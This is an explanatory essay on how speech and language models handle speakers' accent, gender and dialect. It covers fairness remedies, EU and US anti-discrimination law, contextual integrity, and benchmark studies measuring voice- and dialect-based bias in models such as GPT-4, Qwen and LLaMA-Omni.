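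*Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (2026) tests a speech recogniser with several specialised parts. Trained on 100 hours of data, it made 8.0% fewer errors on familiar accents and 5.9% fewer on unfamiliar ones than a comparable model without those parts.

Removing accent information from a trained recogniser is different from training one to ignore accent. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, located the directions in Wav2Vec2's internal vectors that distinguish seven accents, then halved the signal along them. The average word error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best- and worst-recognised accents widened from 21.3 to 21.7 percentage points. Changes that small in 700 clips may be noise, but halving the signal clearly didn't close the gap. Parekh argues that the same features help the model distinguish between accents and between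 speech sounds.

Accent-aware recognition looks like the better choice for a company that serves few accents and has plenty of recordings of each. A national bank will have callers with accents that nobody planned for. A recogniser trained to ignore accent should serve those callers better, without having to guess where they are from.

### Forty qualified candidates

In a hypothetical case, an employer's voice agent interviews two groups of 100 candidates and scores the transcripts, with a pass mark of 60. In each group, 40 people give answers worth 65 points and 60 give answers worth 50. The speech recogniser transcribes one group's accent poorly, and the errors lower every score in that group by 8 points. That group's 40 qualified candidates now score 57 and fail, while the 40 in the other group pass.

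Accent is not an input to the scoring model, so the employer has achieved fairness through unawareness. But the result violates Dwork and colleagues' condition about as badly as possible. Two candidates whose answers are both worth 65 differ by $d = 0$, yet one always passes and the other always fails, so $D = 1$.

Suppose the employer adds 8 points to the score of everyone whom an accent detector flags. If the detector flags 80% of the affected group's qualified candidates, 32 of the 40 now pass. No unqualified candidate passes, because those in the affected group rise from 42 to at most 50, and those flagged by mistake in the other group rise from 50 to 58.

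The employer could more simply lower the cutoff to 55 for everyone, which would admit all 80 qualified candidates and nobody else, without a detector. This works only because good and bad answers score so far apart. If the weaker answers were worth 58, a cutoff low enough to admit candidates in the affected group who scored 57 would also admit 60 unqualified people from the other group. The detector would still restore 32 candidates, but if it wrongly flagged 5% of those 60 people, it would raise three of them from 58 to 66 and they would get in.

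With either remedy, the employer first has to learn that the accent lowers scores by 8 points, which means testing with recordings whose accents it knows. A better recogniser would be preferable to either, because real candidates lose different numbers of points, so a flat bonus gives some too much and others too little. US federal law also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race or national origin, and a bonus for an accent could come close to that.

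### Where the labels come from

An auditor can ask people about their attributes, infer them or use test voices. Ginjala and colleagues relied on self-report, which is the best source for gender and ethnicity, but not every bank customer will answer such questions.

Inference covers everyone, but its mistakes distort the result. Suppose a classifier sorts callers from two equally large groups and is right with probability $p$, and its mistakes have nothing to do with how the callers fared. Each labelled group then contains some members of the other, so

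$$\text{measured gap} = (2p - 1) \times \text{true gap}.$$

If the classifier is 80% accurate, a gap of 15 percentage points in refunds would look like 9. If it mostly detects strong accents, and callers with strong accents get refunds least often, the gap could look too large. The bank can estimate both errors by comparing the classifier's labels with self-reports from a sample of callers.

An auditor who uses test voices doesn't need to label customers and can add street noise to the voices, which Ginjala and colleagues' results suggest is worth doing. Test voices cannot reproduce real disputes, so a careful bank would also check a sample of past calls.

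### What EU law allows for bias testing

The EU AI Act originally made an exception to the GDPR's limits on using sensitive data, but only for providers of high-risk systems testing for bias. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that exception with a wider one, Article 4a, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*. It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The EU's stated reason is that harmful bias can arise in all of these systems and models, for example in a tool that assesses applications for public permits.

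For these newly covered organisations, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and the processing must be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed a looser necessity test, but lawmakers restored the stricter wording, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January for strict necessity, the National Law Review reports.

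An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, so a bank would have to consider synthetic test voices before it labelled customers by ethnicity. The organisation must limit reuse, control access, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It may not give other parties access, which could make it hard to hire an outside auditor.

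A bank that tests for bias by accent, age or gender usually does not need this exception, because the GDPR does not list those attributes as sensitive. Asking callers to report their ethnicity is safer than inferring it, because the Act still bans inferring race from biometric data. Article 4a does not require newly covered organisations to test for bias, so a company can often choose not to find out how its agent treats Black callers, unless another law requires it to.

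The article appears to suit audits better than permanent adjustments. It allows "correction", but an employer that added points to every candidate of a certain ethnicity would need ethnicity data for as long as it kept hiring. That fits poorly with a duty to delete the data once the bias is gone.

### Wrong labels, rigid labels and reused labels

Critics of awareness-based fairness object that systems will misclassify people. In the candidate example, eight qualified people still fail because the detector misses them, and they cannot know why. How serious this objection is depends on how the system uses the label. If the system picks the wrong accent model, it may produce a bad transcript, but it can check the important details by reading them back to the speaker. A wrong guess that changes someone's score is much harder to notice. For speech recognition, a system could also let speakers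 choose their own accent setting.

A related objection is that the categories are too rigid. Teleki and colleagues point out that dialects drift over a lifetime and that conditions affecting speech can progress. Even well-chosen labels can mislead. In Ginjala and colleagues' American recordings, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for people whose first language was Mandarin. An auditor with only those labels might conclude that the recogniser disadvantages native speakers, but the researchers attribute the result to ethnicity, because Black and Native American speakers made up a disproportionate share of the native English group.

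That is a good reason to collect several labels and let people describe themselves in their own terms, but a weaker reason to stop measuring, since a crude category can still reveal a large gap. A system can also adapt to one person's recordings without assigning that person to a group, although Teleki and colleagues warn that this raises questions about who controls the data.

The most serious worry is reuse. A bank that labels callers by accent to check whether its refunds are fair could later use the labels to decide who is offered a loan, or lose them in a data breach. Giving a model the label can also encourage stereotyping. Dwork and colleagues partly anticipated the danger of reuse by separating the company that wants to classify people from a trusted "data owner" that holds their information. They also note that an auditor can certify a system's fairness using data the system never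 receives. The bank's audit team could therefore keep the accent labels from both the refund agent and the marketing department.

Communities can also hold the data themselves. Teleki and colleagues cite Te Hiku Media, which develops speech recognition for and by Māori people, and a Mozilla programme that lets communities receive payment for their data. A company that never possesses the labels cannot repurpose them, though misuse is still possible under either arrangement.

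### When a system has to guess

Most of the aims in this debate require labels for some recordings, but few require a guess about the person who is speaking now.

| Aim | Labelled recordings | Guess about each live speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Measure recognition gaps between accents | Yes | No |
| Train a recogniser to ignore accent | Sometimes | No |
| Check how real customers fared | Yes, for a sample of past calls | No |
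| Steer a recogniser towards the caller's accent | Yes | Yes, unless the caller chooses a setting |
| Add points to an affected candidate's score | Yes | Yes, unless the candidate reports the accent |

The argument that fairness requires awareness is therefore much stronger for testing than for live decisions. Where a live guess helps, as with steering, it can stay inside the recogniser. The bank can use a guess about a caller's accent to transcribe "didn't" correctly, then discard the guess and send the refund model only the words.

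## The view that the use should be judged, not the inference

Some researchers hold that a speaker attribute should shape a system's response only when the task depends on it or the speaker asks the system to consider it. A system may need the speaker's gender to translate into Italian, but not to recommend restaurants. Similarly, a bank could let its speech recogniser use a guess about a speaker's accent but keep that guess out of its refund model.

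### The norms of the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the best-known theory of this kind, contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that ordinary life depends on information flowing between people, and that a flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting. A description of a flow must include the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which the recipient gets it. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

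A man with slurred speech who phones his clinic would expect a nurse to notice and ask about it. If he phones a car insurer, and its voice agent detects a possible stroke and raises his premium, the insurer has learned the same thing from the same sound but used it in a way he never agreed to. A ban on inferring illness from a voice would stop software that helps the nurse as well as the insurer's.

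Nissenbaum treats a new practice that breaks existing norms as suspect, but accepts it if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. Judging voice systems requires that flexibility, because the norms for phone calls developed when clerks answered the calls, heard an accent and soon forgot it.

Her theory is stricter than a rule that limits only use. In *Deregulating Collection* (2017), she argues against replacing limits on collecting data with limits on using it. A bank that kept notes on its callers' illnesses would break the norms of banking even if it never used the notes.

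### Accent in employment law

American employment law comes closer to judging use alone. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows interviewers to hear an applicant's accent, but it forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts accept that penalising an accent can be national-origin discrimination, but they allow an exception, which a federal appeals court set out in *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989).

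Manuel Fragante emigrated from the Philippines to Hawaii at 60 and applied to be a clerk in Honolulu's vehicle licensing office. He scored highest of 721 people on the written test. Two officials interviewed him, found his accent hard to understand and moved him from first to third on the list for two jobs. The clerks dealt with 200 to 300 people a day, many of them angry. Judge Trott wrote that an employer may act on an accent only when it "interferes materially with job performance", and the court ruled for the city.

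The evidence of interference was weak. Two expert witnesses found Fragante comprehensible, and the trial judge accepted that the interviews lacked clear standards and the rating sheet was inadequate. The city relied on the impressions of its two interviewers, and the trial judge came to share them after hearing Fragante testify.

Donaciano Carino, who also had a Filipino accent, had won a similar case, *Carino v. University of Oklahoma Board of Regents* (1984), five years earlier. The university had hired him to supervise a dental laboratory, changed his title without telling him and later gave the supervisor's job to someone else. The trial court found that some of the faculty had assumed he could not supervise because of his national origin and accent. The appeals court upheld an award of back pay, because an accent that doesn't interfere with an employee's duties doesn't justify a demotion.

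The two jobs were different enough to explain much of the contrast. Fragante would have spoken to strangers all day, while Carino's work was mainly technical, and the university conceded that Carino was qualified. But both appeals courts also deferred to the trial judge's findings of fact, so the outcome in each case depended heavily on how that judge assessed the plaintiff's accent.

Dimapasoc (2024), in *Presuming Disparate Treatment*, argues that courts are too quick to believe employers who say that an accent interferes with the job. Research by Spence and colleagues supports that suspicion. They found that bias against accents was linked to the speaker's perceived status, not to how easy the speaker was to understand. Plaintiffs tend to do better when they have direct evidence of prejudice. In *Iyoha v. Architect of the Capitol* (2019), for example, an appeals court revived a worker's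 claims partly because he had evidence that an interviewer was biased against people with accents.

Dimapasoc proposes a test that needs no such evidence. He describes a Jamaican man whom a call centre rejected after an interviewer remarked on his "thick accent". The company invited soft-spoken applicants to try again, but not him. He would have courts presume discrimination when an employer makes allowances for people who are equally hard to understand for other reasons, but not for people with an accent.

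This test would work well for voice agents. A tester could add noise to recordings of Edinburgh callers until the speech recogniser made as many mistakes on them as on recordings of Lagos callers. If the agent then asked the Edinburgh callers to repeat themselves but turned down the Lagos callers, difficulty understanding the callers could not explain the difference.

### Housing, automated interviews and unintended harm

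The Fair Housing Act of 1968 also regulates what people do with what they hear. The landlords in Woodside broke no law by recognising Baugh's dialect, but it would have been illegal to refuse him a viewing because of the race it suggested. Landlords would struggle to use Honolulu's argument, because tenants don't have to explain anything to the public.

Both laws also cover "disparate impact", which occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. The idea is especially useful against software, such as a speech recogniser that garbles an accent, because software has no motive and disparate impact doesn't require proof of one.

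According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*, filed in March 2025, an Indigenous Deaf woman known as D.K., who speaks with a deaf accent, applied to become a seasonal manager at the software company Intuit. She had to complete an automated video interview made by HireVue, and Intuit rejected her. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue* explains that HireVue's software transcribes applicants' answers and alleges that it does so inaccurately for people with accents. The interview also lacked subtitles for some spoken questions and instructions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). Both companies rejected the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI scoring in this interview.

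In an earlier complaint, filed in 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue for scoring applicants partly on their facial expressions and intonation. A rule about relevance is easy to apply to this deliberate use of the voice, because an employer would have to show what intonation has to do with the job. It is harder to apply to D.K.'s complaint, in which nobody chose to use her accent.

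California's rules on automated hiring, in force since 1 October 2025, address both problems. Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025) explains that employers can be liable for a tool that discriminates directly or through disparate impact, and that the rules single out tools that analyse tone of voice as a risk. The rules also flag systems that consider accent or English proficiency, according to Duane Morris' *AI Catches Up to California Employers* (2025). An employer can still use a tool that analyses applicants' voices if it doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

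The federal government has moved the other way. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, began closing charges that relied on disparate impact alone. The order did not change Title VII or state law, so applicants can still sue, but without help from the agency that was best placed to investigate an employer's software.

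### Translating "I am tired"

Some tasks are hard without knowing the speaker's gender. In Italian, a woman says "sono stanca" for "I am tired" and a man says "sono stanco". The English sentence doesn't indicate which to use, but the voice might.

In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2026) studied how speech translation systems choose the gender of words that describe the speaker. They tested two kinds of model on translation from English into Spanish, French and Italian, using recordings of real speakers whose self-identified gender they knew. The better model chose the right form 77 to 81% of the time for women and 91 to 94% for men, depending on the language. The other was right 39 to 50% of the time for women and 73 to 77% for men.

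To find out what the better model would choose without audio, the researchers replaced its representation of the audio with zeros. It then gave masculine forms an average probability of 0.74 to 0.81. The speaker's voice could overcome this bias. For one recording, the model had to translate "become" into Italian. It gave the masculine "diventato" a probability of 0.85 without the audio, but gave the feminine "diventata" 0.99 with it.

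Conti and colleagues then masked small parts of each recording to see which ones changed the gender of the translation. They could reverse the choice in 37 to 47% of cases by masking at most a fifth of the features that mattered most. In the better model, the most influential word in these cases was often "I", which has no gender in writing but carries the speaker's voice when spoken. Formants mattered more than pitch, so disguising pitch alone would probably not hide a speaker's gender from such a system.

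Unlike a linear probe, this experiment shows that the models use the information they detect. It covers only a few hundred words per language. Neither model is among today's best translators, so newer systems may work differently.

The results suggest that a strict ban on inference would leave many avoidable errors in place. A translator that always chose the masculine would be right about every man but wrong about every woman. Listening to the voice corrects most of the errors for women, though it introduces some for men, and the remaining errors probably fall most often on people whose voices do not match their gender. Conti and colleagues suggest that systems could let users state their gender, or could use neutral wording where the source is ambiguous; they don't recommend inferring gender from voice. An Italian translator could say "non ho più energie" ("I have no energy left"), although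 a live interpreter may not always find neutral wording in time.

### Health questions and restaurants

The answers to some health questions also depend on the speaker's sex. If a caller asks whether a haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre is low, the answer is yes for a man and no for a woman who isn't pregnant, because the World Health Organization's lower limits are 130 and 120 respectively. A voice is a poor way to choose between these answers because it may not match the caller's sex and does not reveal a pregnancy, which changes the limit again. The assistant could instead give all the limits in a single sentence.

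*Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models* (Choi, Seol et al., 2025) contrasts health questions with "Please recommend a good restaurant". Nothing in that request depends on gender, so a model that suggested a steakhouse to men and a salad bar to women would be relying on a stereotype. A speaker can make an attribute relevant by asking where people from her country like to eat, but the model would do better to ask which country she is from than to guess from her accent.

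The researchers wrote or adapted 1,151 questions and had eight synthetic voices, four male and four female, ask each one. They played the recordings to six versions of LLaMA-Omni, an openly available speech model, which had to choose between two written answers. For each question they measured how far the answers to the two sets of voices overlapped:

$$J = \frac{\sum_k \min(m_k, f_k)}{\sum_k \max(m_k, f_k)}.$$

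$m_k$ and $f_k$ are the numbers of male and female voices that got answer $k$. $J$ is 1 if the model gives all eight voices the same answer, and 0 if all four men get one answer and all four women get the other. The table shows what Choi and colleagues considered ideal and the range of averages across the six models.

| Type of question | Example | Ideal overlap | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
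| Gender-independent (402) | Recommend a film: action-packed or character-driven? | 1 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Stereotyped (449) | Greeting a new neighbour: a barbecue or swapping recipes? | 1 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| Gender-dependent (300) | "What are my primary gonads?" | 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The models mostly ignored the voice, whether or not gender was relevant, which gave good results for films and bad results for questions about the speaker's body.

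On the stereotyped questions, five of the six models chose the answer associated with men 58 to 81% of the time. (According to the article's text, all six leaned towards that answer, but in its detailed results the sixth was close to an even split.) This was a bias in the answers more than a difference in how the models treated male and female speakers, and it persisted when Choi and colleagues made the voices gender-neutral. They suspect that the bias comes from Whisper, which all six models use to encode speech, because the underlying text models did not lean consistently towards men. But they tested no speech model without Whisper, so the bias could also come from the training that taught the models to answer spoken questions.

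The team also offered a third answer, "Cannot be determined". The largest model chose it for 63% of the gender-dependent questions, which Choi and colleagues regard as a failure to use relevant information. That judgement is questionable, because a model can't establish a person's anatomy from a recording and would have to state a guess as a fact to score perfectly under their scheme. For a real caller, "that depends on your sex" would be a better answer than either option.

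### Benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether a model should adapt to a speaker who hasn't asked it to, and their benchmarks reflect this disagreement. In *SD-Eval*, Ao, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled 7,303 recordings to test how well models respond to emotion, accent, age and background sound. They want systems to be more empathetic, and they count a reply as better if it takes these cues into account.

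In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) wrote neutral sentences and had synthetic voices say each one in two contrasting ways. In one example, a man and a woman both say, "Help me pick workout clothes for the gym." The model reply for the man suggests tank tops and shorts, and the one for the woman suggests sports bras and leggings.

In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) object that benchmarks like these can reward behaviour that others would penalise as stereotyping. They say that *SD-Eval* even rewards a model for mimicking the speaker's accent unasked. In their own benchmark, personalisation by age or gender is appropriate only when the speaker requests it. Training a model to score higher on one benchmark could therefore lower its score on another.

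Treating emotion separately from gender resolves part of the dispute, because adapting to what speakers express needs much less justification than adapting to what their voices reveal unintentionally. Another of Yang and colleagues' examples is "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!", said either sincerely or sarcastically. The speaker uses tone to convey the meaning, so a model that ignores it misinterprets the sentence. But someone who says "help me pick workout clothes" in a female voice is not using that voice to convey a preference for leggings.

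In *AURAL*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) adopt a compromise. They train speech models partly on short written reasoning about recordings and require that reasoning to describe how a voice sounds, not who the speaker is. They allow, for example, reasoning that a shaky voice with long pauses calls for reassurance before advice. They allow perceived age, gender or accent only as an impression that is relevant to the reply, such as a childlike voice that calls for simpler wording. They prohibit inferences about lasting personality traits, illness and social status.

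This rule would prevent many unfounded claims. It also seems to have little downside, because the voice often doesn't matter. When the AURAL team screened 1.69 million clips of human speech for cases where the delivery should materially change the reply, they kept about 75,000, or 4%. But a model could still go from "a high, light voice" to suggesting leggings without calling the speaker a woman. The rule also applies to the training examples and not directly to the finished model, which reasons in numerical vectors instead of sentences. The last stage of training rewards good answers reached through brief reasoning, with no separate reward for following the rule.

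### Who decides what is relevant?

People can agree that only relevant attributes should count and still disagree about most cases. In *ParaS2S*, Yang and colleagues used a language model to filter out questions to which the speaker's style or identity made no difference. They give "Who is the president of the US?" as an irrelevant case and "How should I dress for the upcoming wedding?" as one in which gender matters, though many people asking the second question would want help with the dress code first.

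Companies have an interest in defining relevance broadly, as employers do when they say a job requires clear speech. Customers' tastes complicate this further. Fragante argued that the trial judge had accepted listeners' prejudice as a reason not to hire him. The appeals court found that the judge had not, so it did not have to decide how far an employer may cater to a public that dislikes an accent. A developer who trains a model on users' ratings faces the same question. If most users like gendered clothing advice, the training will reward it, regardless of what the minority thinks.

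It would help to require companies to explain why a high-risk inference is relevant before they draw it, as Wachter and Mittelstadt propose. Employers already face a weaker version of this duty after they make a decision. According to HR Dive, the EEOC says courts expect employers who base a decision on an accent to provide evidence, not unsupported assertions.

### Asking the speaker

Asking usually gives a more reliable answer than inferring, and it lets people decide how to describe themselves. Its cost is an interruption. Suppose a translator expects to use $n$ words that mark the speaker's gender, gets each one wrong with probability $e$, and each error bothers the speaker by an amount $w$. Asking once, at a cost of $c$, is worthwhile if

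$$c < n\,e\,w.$$

The better model in Conti and colleagues' study was wrong about 20% of the time for women. In a conversation with ten gendered words, a woman would hear about two errors, so she should prefer being asked her gender unless the question is more than twice as annoying as being misgendered once. Saving her answer makes the case for asking stronger, because she has to answer only once. Guessing may be better for a single sentence in an emergency.

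A recogniser can't ask callers about their accent before it can understand their answers, though an app could offer a setting. Some people would rather not tell a company about their gender or health, and they should be able to decline and get a neutral answer. Asking about an attribute also doesn't make it relevant. A bank that asked callers where they were from before deciding on refunds would provoke complaints, which is a good reason to think it shouldn't silently infer the answer either.

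### Detecting a forbidden use

A rule about use is harder to enforce than a ban on access. An inspector can confirm that the refund model receives only a transcript. But if the model receives the audio for a legitimate purpose, such as noticing sarcasm, the inspector has to show that accent did not also affect the refund.

Fragante at least had the interviewers' notes, which mentioned his accent, and a letter explaining that other applicants communicated better. A caller whom a voice agent turns down may have nothing like that, so an outsider would have to make many matched calls. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refund rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each accent is roughly

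$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With rates of 70% and 55%, as in the example of the Edinburgh and Lagos callers, that means about 160 calls per accent. If the rates were 70% and 65%, it would take nearly 1,400. Using several speakers for each accent, as a careful tester should, would usually raise the number. Few outsiders could make that many calls about invented card charges without the bank noticing, and doing so might be illegal.

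The bank could run the same test in an afternoon, so enforcement depends largely on making companies test their systems and keep the results. California employers must keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). With those records, a lawyer could compare a rejected applicant's treatment with that of other applicants, if someone can establish which of the others had the same accent.

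## Do speech models treat speakers differently when the words are the same?

The invented bank played the same sentence in two voices and counted the refunds. Researchers have run similar tests on real models, first with written dialects and more recently with voices. Most of the speech models they tested give answers that vary with the voice in some way, but the size of the effect depends on the task, and the speakers who are treated worse differ from model to model.

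### Dialect in writing

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the matched-guise method to text. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, the dialect that Purnell and colleagues call AAVE, with translations into standard American English. One tweet has "I be so happy", for example, and its partner has "I am so happy". They put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded how probable the model thought various words were as the next one. The association score for a word $x$ is

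$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)},$$

where $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the sentences containing the African American and standard versions of tweet $i$. A positive score means that the model associates the word more with the African American version. Taking the ratio removes the effect of how common the word is in general.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When they asked explicitly about Black people, its top five words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". They call the associations with the dialect covert prejudice and those with the named group overt prejudice. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more covert prejudice. GPT-3.5, which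 OpenAI had trained on human feedback, had more positive overt associations than its predecessor, but its covert ones were about the same.

The models also gave the average job about 4% less probability after a tweet in African American English than after one in standard English. They associated African American English most with jobs such as cook and guard, and standard English with jobs such as professor and psychologist. These associations explained 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. Among the newer models, the link was weak and not statistically significant for GPT-3.5, and the researchers could not run this analysis on GPT-4.

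In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These results show that grammar can change a model's decision when it has little else to go on. They don't predict what a model would do with real evidence, since no court would decide a case on an unrelated tweet.

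Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three newer models rate the same pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models favoured standard English when they saw one tweet at a time, and the gap generally grew when they saw both together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more dialect bias than one who has it score each applicant separately. Some other versions of Llama, one of the three models, did not consistently show a larger gap when they saw both tweets together.

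Telling the models which dialect they were reading often widened the side-by-side gap. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that overt prejudice is milder. The two findings may not conflict, though, because Hofmann's team named a race and Kondapally's named a dialect. A model could easily have learned to describe Black people favorably but still judge the way some of them write unfavorably.

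Bias in text models can also change direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of résumé screening by 14 models. Among OpenAI's models, a 2023 version favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 version favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and the 2026 version had no detectable gap. The audit tested race and gender rather than dialect, so it doesn't show whether covert dialect prejudice has declined too.

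### Forty questions in twelve voices

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues ran the most detailed test of open-ended advice from speech models, using models that could rarely name an accent. They wrote 40 questions that someone might ask an assistant, on subjects such as negotiating a salary, renting a flat and getting a refund, and added a second version of each with hesitations. Voice-cloning software spoke every version in 12 voices, one male and one female for each of six accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and southern British. The team played these 960 recordings to LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni and collected 2,880 replies.

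Gemini 3 Flash then scored each reply for helpfulness from 1 to 5, without being told which voice had asked the question. Across all three models, accent had no significant effect on the scores (p = .33) and explained about 0.2% of their variation. But Gemini gave so many replies a 3 that it could have missed small differences.

The researchers next had Gemini compare replies in pairs. Replies to Eastern European voices won only 31.6% of their comparisons, the lowest rate of any accent, but about a quarter of those comparisons were ties. Without the ties, these replies won 142 times and lost 192 times, a win rate of 43%. The difference is statistically significant (p = .007), but the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence because the researchers were testing the accent that had come last out of six and used each reply in several comparisons.

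People saw clearer differences. Eighteen participants read sets of four replies to the same question and chose the most and least helpful in each set. Their choices imply that a reader would prefer a reply to a US voice over a reply to an Eastern European voice about 64% of the time, and over a reply to a Chinese voice about 62% of the time. Both differences are significant. Replies to Indian voices ranked highest, although British respondents in Levon and colleagues' survey had placed "Indian" among the ten lowest-rated accents. The models therefore do not seem to have simply copied people's ranking of accents.

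The models were almost equally polite to everyone, and 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties, but their advice was less helpful for some voices. Most replies that scored 1 or 2 for helpfulness lacked specific guidance, and their median length was 269 characters, against 517 for replies that scored 4 or 5. The models gave these low-scoring replies to the Eastern European woman's voice 41.7% of the time and to the southern British woman's voice 25.0% of the time. A real caller would struggle to notice this because she would never see the fuller answer given to another voice.

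Mishearing probably doesn't explain the gap in OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, which transcribed the Eastern European voices more accurately than any others, with a word error rate of 5.8%. LFM2-Audio, which had the widest accent gap in helpfulness, had an error rate of 57.4% for these voices and 15.1% for the southern British ones. Some of those errors arose because it answered the question instead of transcribing it, but poor comprehension may still account for much of its gap. Qwen3-Omni produced only four of the 879 low-scoring replies, so a bank would have less to worry about with it than with either of the others.

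The main weakness is the small number of voices. The uncertainty in an accent's average score is roughly

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{voice}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{reply}}^2}{n},$$

where $k$ is the number of voices, $n$ the number of replies, and the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variation between voices of the same accent and between replies to the same voice. Here $n$ is 480 for each accent, but $k$ is only 2. More questions would shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged. If the Eastern European woman had an unusually hesitant manner, or the software cloned her badly, the results could look just like bias against her accent.

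*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) used the same 12 voices but no automated judge. It measured the length of each reply and how closely its meaning matched the question. LFM2-Audio's replies to the Eastern European woman were 18 words shorter than those to the Eastern European man, but they stayed closer to the question (a similarity of 0.77 versus 0.65). Averaged over the three models, Gemini rated replies to her as less helpful than replies to him, so the choice of measure can change who appears to be worse off. The paper's user study also found exceptions to the polite tone. Several participants objected to a reply that asked the speaker to repeat the question in English.

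### Multiple-choice tests

In *VoiceBBQ*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025) adapted BBQ, a written test in which a model reads a short story about people from different groups and answers a question that invites a stereotype. They turned 58,492 stories into speech with 16 synthetic voices, four for each combination of gender and American or British accent. In LLaMA-Omni, changing the speaker's gender shifted the bias score by 5.3 percentage points on questions about social class and by 4.0 points on questions about gender identity. Accent also significantly changed its answers in both categories. Qwen2-Audio showed no significant changes in any of the 11 categories.

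The voice in *VoiceBBQ* belongs to the narrator, not to anyone in the story, so the test measures whether a voice changes a model's answers about other people, not whether the model treats the speaker worse. Choi and colleagues attribute the contrast between the models to their audio encoders, since LLaMA-Omni's developers left its encoder unchanged during training while Qwen2-Audio's developers trained theirs further. But Choi and colleagues had suggested beforehand that leaving the encoder unchanged would make LLaMA-Omni less sensitive to the voice, and two models are too few to establish the cause.

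*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents BiasInEar, a test that uses 400 exam-style multiple-choice questions. Synthetic voices read them in American, British and Indian English, two accents of Mandarin and two of Korean, with a male and a female voice for each. With the options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered between 80.0% and 82.0% of the English questions correctly, whatever the voice's accent or gender. Reversing the options lowered its accuracy for every voice, by between 0.5 and 6.75 percentage points. Across the nine models in the study, the order of the options generally mattered more than who was speaking.

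Scores sometimes differed by several percentage points between voices. On the Chinese questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.75% for the woman with a Beijing accent and 62.75% for the man, a gap of 16 questions. Shamsaie and Modarressi found larger gaps between English accents than BiasInEar found for Gemini. On spoken comprehension questions, gpt-realtime-2 scored 93.8% for General American, 91.2% for Indian English and 89.6% for Spanish-accented English.

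### Jobs, loans and recommendations

A speaker's voice can sway a model more when the model has to judge the speaker than when it answers a factual question, such as one about chemistry. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations*, tested such judgments with short speeches in which people described their background and asked for a job, an award or an assignment. Synthetic voices that differed in age, gender or accent delivered each speech, and four models answered yes or no.

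For each speech, the researchers took the absolute difference between groups in the probability of a "yes", then averaged these differences across speeches to get a score. With two groups and one answer per recording, the score is the share of speeches for which the decision changed with the voice. The table shows scores averaged over the three kinds of decision.

| Model | Age | Gender | Accent |
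|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.198 | 0.172 | 0.047 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.201 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.169 | 0.156 | 0.073 |

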